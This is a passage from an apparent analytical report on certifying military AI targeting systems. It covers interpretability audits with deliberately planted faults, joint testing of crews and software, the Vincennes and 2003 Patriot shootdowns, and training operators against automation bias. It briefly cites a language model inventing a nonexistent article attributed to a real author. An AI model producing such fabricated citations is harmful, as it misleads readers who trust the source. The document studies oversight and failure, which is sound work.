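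In late 2026 several results suggested that this detour was often unnecessary. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neurons in an open language model have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits.

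His result for image models is more relevant to targeting. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image classifier were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. If this also holds for military detectors, an analyst might find a neuron that responds to sand and raises the launcher score. The analyst could then switch it off and rerun the test images to see how many detections depended on it.

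Other measurements support parts of this picture. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions of single neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, in a comparison with random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that explanations in terms of neurons need not be more complicated than those in terms of separately trained features.

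Larger models are harder to analyse this way, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports the same switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or part of a word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, and an analyst would have to follow all of them to explain one answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the methods work on the leading laboratories' closed models.

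### What certification would require

An authority could not yet certify a targeting system by studying its internal parts. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, while many targeting systems use image detectors that suppliers have compressed to run on a drone. Researchers would have to repeat the work on those detectors, with infrared and satellite images as well as ordinary photographs.

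They would also have to measure how many flaws an audit misses. Developers could train some copies of a detector with deliberate faults, such as a reliance on sand or snow, and mix them with sound copies. Auditors would then examine all the copies without knowing which were faulty. Under the zero-failure rule, they would have to find all of 59 planted faults to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 per cent. Even then, accidental faults might be harder to find than planted ones.

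Coverage would also have to improve. In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative role, leaving 2 to 4 per cent of those roles unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 gaps. Many would be harmless, but nobody could rule out in advance that some would affect a strike. Even with a good description of every neuron, an official would not know how often the whole system mistakes a bus for a launcher. To be useful for certification, the analysis would have to predict failures that testers could then reproduce.

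### Does a high-stakes system need an explanation?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin believes that authorities should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she warns that added explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. The failures of heat maps support this warning. An added explanation is also usually simpler than the model, so it must sometimes misrepresent what the model does.

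*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. It says most developers never try to build a readable one. A buyer can test this claim by requiring suppliers to try, then comparing both models on the independent test set. For a program that scores people or buildings from a table of records, as Lavender reportedly did, the readable model may well be just as accurate, and an official could see which facts raised a person's score. For a detector that works from raw images, the readable model is more likely to lose accuracy, which would mean more missed launchers or false alarms.

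A readable system can still be wrong. An engineer could follow the arithmetic in the Patriot's clock calculation at Dhahran, but recordings of the system in use exposed the error. This supports the rival view that tested reliability is enough. Armies cannot fully explain how sniffer dogs recognise explosives, but they rely on the dogs because handlers can test them on hidden samples. The White House memorandum of June 2026, which does not require explainability, is close to this view.

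A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test, which weakens that view. The Air Force learned by testing that its experimental program failed with a new sensor, but not why. An explanation could have helped the Air Force predict where else the program would fail. Reliability is therefore a stronger argument for a system with a narrow, stable task than for one that may be sent to a new country in the first week of a war.

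Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. The legal argument for looking inside the model relies on a strict reading of this duty, under which a commander who cannot say why a program chose a building has not verified anything. But the article only requires the commander to verify the target. A commander can do that with fresh drone footage of the building, just as a commander can check an informant's report without knowing how the informant's memory works.

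To verify a recommendation, the commander needs to know which records the program used and how old they are. Knowing which records were used lets the commander check that a second source is independent of them. Software can list the records and their dates even if nobody can explain how the model weighed them.

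## Testing the crew and the machine together

A list of records and their dates helps an operator only if the operator thinks to read it and has time. To find out whether both are true, testers have to watch a crew use the system. An authority cannot learn this by testing the software alone or by examining operators on how well they know it.

Testing a program and its operators separately and then combining the results can give a badly wrong estimate of how many errors will get through. Suppose a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. In a separate test using mostly clear images, operators stop 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so the authority expects 5 errors to get through. But 30 of the program's 50 errors occur in haze, which also makes the images harder for operators to check. If they stop one in five of those errors and nine in ten of the rest,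 24 errors in haze and 2 others get through, for a total of 26.

Operators also adjust to the machine. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air-defence systems, warns in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that long periods of successful operation lead to complacency. Suppose an update cuts the program's errors from 50 to 20, but operators, who now seldom see an error, stop only 10 per cent of them instead of 60 per cent. The number of errors that get through falls only from 20 to 18.

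### How to run a joint test

The test crews should have the same mix of experience as the crews who will use the system and should have taken the same course. Testers need to check before the trial that the crews have reached the course's standard. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad result came from the software or from poor preparation. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, describes this problem in a trial of new Patriot software. The crews had completed their training events without meeting the performance objectives, and planners rewrote parts of the trial to work around what the crews could not do. Congress's auditors call such an exercise a "hollow test" because it meets the requirement to hold a test but adds no knowledge about the system.

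The workload should be realistic too. For the launcher program, that could mean a full night shift with several video feeds, radio traffic and a commander who interrupts. Testers then plant wrong recommendations among the correct ones, without telling the crew when to expect them. Some should repeat errors the system made in earlier tests, and others should be new. Testers should also include cases where the machine is right but the crew has reason to expect something else, such as a routine flight soon after an air attack warning.

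In a hypothetical example, ten crews each work through 300 recommendations over several shifts. Testers have planted six errors in each crew's set, for a total of 60 errors among 3,000 recommendations.

| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | Crews refused 42 of 60 wrong recommendations |
| Catch rate within the time limit | 60% | 36 of the 42 refusals came in time |
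| False rejections | 3% | Crews refused 88 of 2,940 correct recommendations |
| Decision time | Median 20 seconds | The slowest tenth took more than 50 seconds |

Without a crew, all 60 errors would have gone through. The crews stopped 36 of them, and the 24 that went through include six that operators spotted too late. The crews also refused 88 correct recommendations, and some of those refusals could be fatal if the system defends a base against missiles. An authority that looked only at the catch rate would miss these mistaken refusals.

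The 95 per cent interval for the 60 per cent figure runs from about 47 to 71 per cent, and it would be wider if some crews were much better than others. The figure may also be too high, because one error in 50 could be far more than operators will see in service, and a crew that has just caught an error is likely to be more watchful. Testers should therefore report separately how each crew handled its first error. Ten crews provide only ten such results, which is a good reason to use more crews.

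Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measurements. Hawley found that testers tended to treat operator performance as a secondary matter they could cover by asking users for their opinions. Operators new to a system often do not know enough about it to recognise what they are missing.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and that the crew was adequately trained for its mission.

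The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The ship's data tapes show it climbing steadily towards its assigned height of 14,000 feet.

| Time (UTC) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Operators follow the aircraft out of Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
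| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer suggests it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain postpones firing |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude follow within the minute |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship fires two missiles |

The report of an F-14 came from a misread identification signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio challenges with a code, and Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's civilian code throughout the flight. But the identification supervisor also used a separate device that accepted replies from a chosen area, and this area did not move with the aircraft he had selected. It stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. The supervisor saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14.

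One operator then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the operator may have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing, or that stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at about the time of the launch, which made the error look more convincing. The aircraft was at that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell.

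The displays contributed to both mistakes. The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers watched large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude as it changed. Operators could label aircraft on these screens, and one had labelled the airliner an F-14. The officers therefore saw the false label on the large screens but not the changing altitude, which was evidence against it. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive numbers on a small read-out while the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

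Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over the job of coordinating the ship's air defence. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the findings, thought this had weakened the scrutiny of reports from the consoles. The crew had practised the new arrangement, but Crist did not think the drills could have warned Rogers of the problem. An exercise with planted false reports might have done so.

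Crew members on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing, and two of them took it for an airliner. The frigate's captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. Even so, his crew's readings show that people using other equipment could get the correct altitude.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. Crowe still wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S.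 Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. This was therefore not a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. A joint test that included only machine errors would not have revealed the danger of a crew disregarding correct data, since a crew could have scored well by distrusting the system.

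### What the Aegis tests had left out

Congress's auditors published a critical report on Aegis testing three weeks after the shootdown. They had finished their interviews in March, so their criticisms were not hindsight. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that they found many limitations in tests at the contractor's site in Moorestown, New Jersey. The site was on land and could not fire missiles, and its version of the system differed from the one that went to sea.

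The trials at sea had a more basic weakness: crews could work out the likely direction, timing and type of threat before it arrived. Threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range just before an attack. Such a trial may show that a crew can shoot down a target it is expecting, but it provides little evidence about whether the crew would recognise an airliner in the middle of a gunfight.

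After the shootdown, Fogarty recommended exercises in which some drones fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers. This would let testers count airliners wrongly engaged as well as attackers missed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft, so 18 per cent were against friendly forces. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because he includes one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. Two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

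The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March when a battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found that several weaknesses coincided.

Patriot classified objects partly by how they flew. Its rules for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

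A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the mistake. The transponder had passed a ground check, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. They thought it had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted challenges but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the lack of these codes made the accident more likely, though the codes would have helped only if the transponder could still answer in that mode.

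The battery also lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

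The British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two may be counting from different moments. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained and the British inquiry calls them fully trained, which could both be true if they had recently passed their course. The inquiry also said they had practised on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The US Army's own inquiry criticised the course for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

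### An order that fired a missile

The second shootdown followed a precaution that commanders had introduced because of the first. As Hawley explains, Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado was lost, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each target before the system could fire.

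About ten days later, radar interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when he was killed (The Register, 2004).

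The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. The officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. A joint rehearsal of the new procedure, with one false track included, could have revealed the ambiguity before the procedure was used in combat. Commanders changed how people and machine worked together without changing the software, so a retest that covered only software changes would have missed the problem.

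### What the Army already knew

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify what it was tracking, which was the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training. According to Ding, the Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's identification equipment had performed poorly in the war and that earlier training exercises had exposed this. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

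The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the classification errors, and the central omission was that no test had checked whether they could. In a joint test, the Army could have shown crews a friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as a missile and counted how many held their fire in the time available. If few did, the Army would have known that the crews were a weak last safeguard.

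When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, when they had too little time to direct each engagement by hand. Hawley argues that apparent success then made the Army complacent, and that it cut training and used less experienced crews. He had warned about these risks in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

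However, crews still needed the automatic mode against large salvos of ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, which Hawley says effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Joint trials can show the drawbacks of such a restriction if testers measure missed missiles and decision time as well as friendly aircraft engaged.

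The Army tested crew and machine together when it tried out new Patriot software after the war. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" but were largely ignored in the request to release the software. This was partly because the Army's independent evaluator could require a plan to repair faulty equipment but could not require the commands responsible for training to respond. As a result, there could be nobody obliged to fix a failure caused by the crew and machine together.

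### Crews, complexity or procurement

Early accounts of the Vincennes blamed the crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. A rival explanation, the theory of normal accidents, holds that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems will eventually combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents.

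Ding, a political scientist, argues that the causes arise earlier than either explanation suggests. He traces such accidents to the waterfall model of software development, in which a buyer fixes the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it only near the end. Under this model, designers can produce confusing displays because they do not know how crews work, fail to anticipate how crews will use the system, and learn of faults only when repairs have become too expensive.

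Ding's best evidence from Aegis is the lack of an altitude trend on its displays. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then attended one meeting of a few hours, which was too little to design a display for people. More than ten years later, Crowe asked for much the same information on the large screens.

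Ding finds a similar pattern in the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the controls. When the Navy surveyed crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding contrasts this with the software that planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the system struggled with the number of flights, they made several repairs within 12 hours.

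Crew error may partly explain what happened on the Vincennes. The air-defence officer beside Rogers could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, and the Sides's crew read it correctly. But crew error does not explain why the large display left the altitude out. It is an even weaker explanation for Patriot, whose crews did much as the Army had taught them.

Complexity best explains the loss of the F/A-18, where a false track, an automatic mode and an ambiguous order combined. It explains the loss of the Tornado less well, because tests had already revealed the misclassification. In the Vincennes case, some analysts suspect a chance mix-up of track numbers. Aegis had replaced the airliner's original number, 4474, which then referred to a distant American aircraft. Fogarty's timeline shows that one operator looked up the old number for five seconds, but a different operator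 was the main source of the reports of descent. Fogarty examined the data link between the ships and ruled out a mix-up there. Ding argues that even if a mix-up occurred, designers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert.

The evidence suggests that procurement led to the poor Aegis display and Patriot's uncorrected errors, but procurement does not fully explain the deaths. Better consultation with users in the 1980s would not have delivered the battery's communications equipment or repaired the Tornado's transponder. Ding's comparison is also limited because it covers only three accidents and one success, and the success involved flight-planning software, which did not have to tell friend from enemy. To show how much early consultation reduces accidents, researchers would need to compare many programmes, including those that had little contact with users and no accident.

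Patriot's history also suggests that hearing from users earlier is not enough. The Army had the test results and, without redesigning the system, could have warned crews, tightened the classification rules or reserved the automatic mode for missile salvos. Similarly, a restart would have contained the 1991 clock fault at Dhahran before the new software arrived.

A buyer can start joint tests long before final acceptance. An experiment with a mock-up could have addressed Jaffe's dispute. Testers would have shown 20 crews the same approaching aircraft, given half of them a display with the altitude trend, and counted how many crews in each group reported a descent that was not happening. This would have required no missile or finished ship, so it could have been done early enough for RCA to change the design.

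## Training operators to doubt the machine

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed training that taught it to trust the system. Training can therefore create automation bias as well as reduce it. An authority that relies on operators to catch errors has to check what their training teaches.

### Why operators stop checking

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, an operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a lorry that the launcher program has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a real launcher because the program raised no alarm.

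Operators rely too much on a program partly because its errors are rare. If it is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles 100 per shift, the operator will see an error about once in ten shifts. On the other nine, checking will seem a waste of effort. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

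Workload also matters. If recommendations arrive every 30 seconds and each takes 80 seconds to check, an operator can check fewer than four in ten. Too little work is a problem too, because people are poor at watching for rare events. Hawley recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

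Fluent or confident output makes errors harder to notice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) explains automation bias with the example of a language model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author. A hurried reader sees a source and assumes the claim is sound. Telling operators what to do has a similar effect. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reviews research in which operators checked the underlying information less carefully when the automation recommended an action.

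Operators can lose the skill they need to check an automated system, or never acquire it. On manual equipment, beginners practise simple cases before hard ones. An automated system handles the simple cases and may also filter out details that an expert would use to judge the hard ones. Hawley and colleagues ask whether crews should learn on less automated equipment first, but leave the question open. Trainees on the launcher program, for example, could search raw images for several weeks before using it.

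### Teaching when the system fails

Most courses teach people to operate a system, so a graduate may use every control quickly and still not know when the system's recommendations are likely to be wrong. A course on failures for the launcher program would have different exercises.

| Course on operating the program | Course on its failures |
|---|---|
| Open a detection and zoom in | Compare the program's results on sand, grass and snow |
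| Read the confidence score | See how often detections scored 0.9 were wrong in haze |
| Approve or refuse a recommendation | Spot an ordinary lorry on sand that the program calls a launcher |
| Report a technical fault | Find a launcher in an image where the program reported nothing |

Instructors need detailed test results for the exercises in the second column. If testers report only an average score, instructors cannot teach operators where the system makes errors.

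A warning can help if it is specific. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder in which people coped with imperfect automation as long as they knew what kind of errors to expect and why. Automation that was right less than 75 per cent of the time was worse than none. That threshold may not apply to other tasks, but Maven's reported recognition rate of about 60 per cent would fall below it.

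In a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective design measures got people to question a system's advice and verify it independently. Operators can sit through a general lecture on automation bias without doing either, so a lecture is unlikely to be enough.

Trainees can practise both if instructors expose them to real failures. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot training include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed but warned against only replaying those incidents. Crews would learn to recognise those faults and regard them as solved, but they would face different ones in the next war. Instructors should therefore vary the failures, and examiners should include some that the course did not cover.

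The evidence for this method is mostly indirect. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people stay more alert when they occasionally see an aid fail, but their comparison concerned the aid's accuracy, not training. An armed force could test the method directly by giving 40 operators the same lecture on the launcher program's weaknesses, having half of them also work through exercises in which it fails, and comparing how many new errors each group catches a few months later.

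Operators can also doubt a machine too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues regard the Vincennes incident as an example, because the Aegis system had correct data on the airliner. The aim is for operators to trust a system more in some conditions than in others, but Hawley and colleagues were not sure that even well-prepared crews could do this reliably.

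### What the Navy taught after the Vincennes

After the shootdown, the Office of Naval Research sponsored a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One part was a course that taught officers to question their own conclusions about an approaching aircraft. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, based the course on interviews about nine real incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage a contact whose intent was unknown. Less experienced officers tended to look only at an aircraft's speed, height, distance and course. More experienced officers also asked how it could have found their ship and why it would attack that ship instead of a better target nearby.

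The course taught a four-step method. An officer who suspects an attack first builds a story of what must have happened, and what should happen next, if the aircraft is hostile. The officer then tests the story against the evidence, judges how many unlikely assumptions it needs, and plans for the possibility that it is wrong.

One of the incidents, in the Gulf of Sidra off Libya, shows how this works. An aircraft appeared at close range, flew towards an American ship, ignored a radio warning and then began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by assuming that the attacker's radar had broken. The captain thought, correctly, that it was a friendly pilot with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular pattern that signals a returning aircraft. Both explanations assumed broken equipment, but an attacker was unlikely to circle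 in plain view. The captain held fire while getting his weapons ready.

In another exercise, an instructor told trainees that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, even though every observation was correct. Once they had explained how that could be, the instructor said the crystal ball had ruled out their explanation too, and they had to find another. After about half an hour of practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without being asked. A targeting operator could use the same method on a program's recommendation by assuming that the building is not a barracks and asking why the program would still nominate it. One possible answer is that the program used an old record, which the operator can look for.

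The course also taught officers to deliberate only when they had time, a mistake would have serious consequences and the situation was unusual. Otherwise, they should act at once. Experienced officers gained time by considering the range at which this enemy had fired in the past, instead of using the maximum range in the manual.

Cohen and colleagues tested the course in two studies. They paused a simulated air-defence scenario three times and asked officers to assess one aircraft. The first study compared trained officers with a control group, and the second compared officers before and after training.

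| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 40 trained, 20 controls | 35, all trained |
| Length of training | 90 minutes | Two sessions of two hours |
| Conflicting evidence found at each pause | 1.4 items, against 0.9 for controls | 2.6 items, against 1.6 before |
| Possible assessments suggested at each pause | 3.6, against 3.3 for controls | 3.8, against 2.7 before |
| Agreement with an expert, in one of two scenarios | 77%, against 43% for controls | 81%, against 60% before |

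These are large gains for so little training, though the difference in possible assessments was not statistically significant in the first study. Trained officers in that study were also about twice as likely to make a contingency plan for an engagement. Learning to doubt did not lower officers' confidence in their preferred assessment, which rose slightly in both studies, although neither rise was clearly significant.

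The results for accuracy are weaker than the table suggests. In each study, agreement with the expert improved in one of the two scenarios and did not change in the other. The expert had also designed the scenarios, so agreement partly measures how well officers guessed what he had in mind. Because participants could not fire or manoeuvre, the studies cannot show whether training prevents mistaken shootdowns. The studies also tested officers' doubt about their own conclusions, not about a machine's advice. The skills probably overlap, and the researchers had begun to adapt the course for helicopter pilots with decision aids.

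*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to test whole teams in the final TADMUS experiment. Eight six-person teams would receive training and use a new decision display, and eight other teams would have neither. All the programme's training would have taken about 12½ hours, so the researchers chose about 5½ hours of it. If the trained teams did better, the comparison could not show whether the training or the display was responsible. Five more teams used the display without training, but mainly to refine the procedure. The trials were still under way when the paper appeared in June 1999.

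### How the Army retrained Patriot crews

Hawley and colleagues report that the Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns concluded Patriot was too dangerous a weapon for crews with so little training. They also compared the time American crews took to qualify with the time for similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
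| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

Research on expertise suggested that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become even entry-level experts in a complex job. The American assistants had far less, and more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance. Israeli operators had to take regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

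The comparison by Hawley and colleagues shows that two organisations with similar work thought eight or nine months of training far too short. It contains no error rates, so it cannot show how many mistakes an extra year would prevent. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that the Israelis had found the right length.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes how the Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong and added oversight of engagement decisions. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system to find out why it classified a track as it did. Engineers also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the risky habit of putting launchers on standby.

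Hawley's team also worked with the air-defence school to demonstrate a course based on deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat realistic exercises under an expert who corrects their mistakes as they go. Patriot units had often relied on free play, in which crews worked through a scenario with little supervision or feedback. The demonstration, with soldiers from an operational unit, gave positive results. Units could then acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

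Hawley thought the gains were fragile for other reasons too. Staff turnover was so high that people often left a post before they had mastered it. The Army had not substantially lengthened its courses by 2017. Improvements to the equipment also created more work for instructors, because new controls required new procedures. The Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, reported after a later trial that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

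Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A crew that cannot judge whether a track is a missile can only approve what the system recommends, so requiring the crew's approval adds little. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he thought it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. He may be too pessimistic about decision aids in general, since his experience comes mainly from air defence, where crews may have only seconds. Staff who choose buildings to strike can have hours if their commanders allow it.

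### When a little knowledge of AI does harm

Armed forces could try to reduce automation bias by teaching operators more about AI. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn examined the effect of such knowledge among about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft in a series of drawings belonged to their own forces or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds.

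In most test rounds, participants then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in testing. They also asked participants how much they had used AI, heard about it and knew about it, and combined the answers into an index of AI background. The table shows the estimated share of answers that participants changed after AI advice.

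| Measure | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence, which beginners often develop when they know enough to feel competent but not enough to recognise a technology's limits. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave operators worse off than no course.

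The figures include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they do not measure errors directly. But if the advice was right only about half the time, as the random assignment implies, following it more often could not have made people more accurate on average. The result at the top of the knowledge scale is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

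Skill at the task itself had a similar effect. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The average participant scored about 53 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and so had little basis for rejecting wrong advice. An armed force would probably gain more by teaching operators to recognise targets than by teaching them how neural networks work.

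### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, apparently counting trials with correct advice in the total. Among wrong-advice trials alone, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3 per cent and the public in 18.2 per cent. Subtracting these estimates from 100 would overstate how often participants caught the AI's errors, because anyone who had already misidentified the aircraft in the same way had no reason to change their answer.

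The cadets were also more likely than the public to take account of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public changed almost the same share in both cases. This gives an authority a reason to show operators the system's test results, preferably for the conditions they face that day.

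The study does not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets did better in practice, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52, and knew more about AI. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for both of these, as well as for age and sex. But the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets may also have been more careful before their training began, since West Point selects its entrants.

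Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training had not reduced algorithm aversion. This result is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their total of 1,592 public trials is about the number expected if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the total includes people who already agreed with the advice, many of these "rejections" were correct answers that participants kept.

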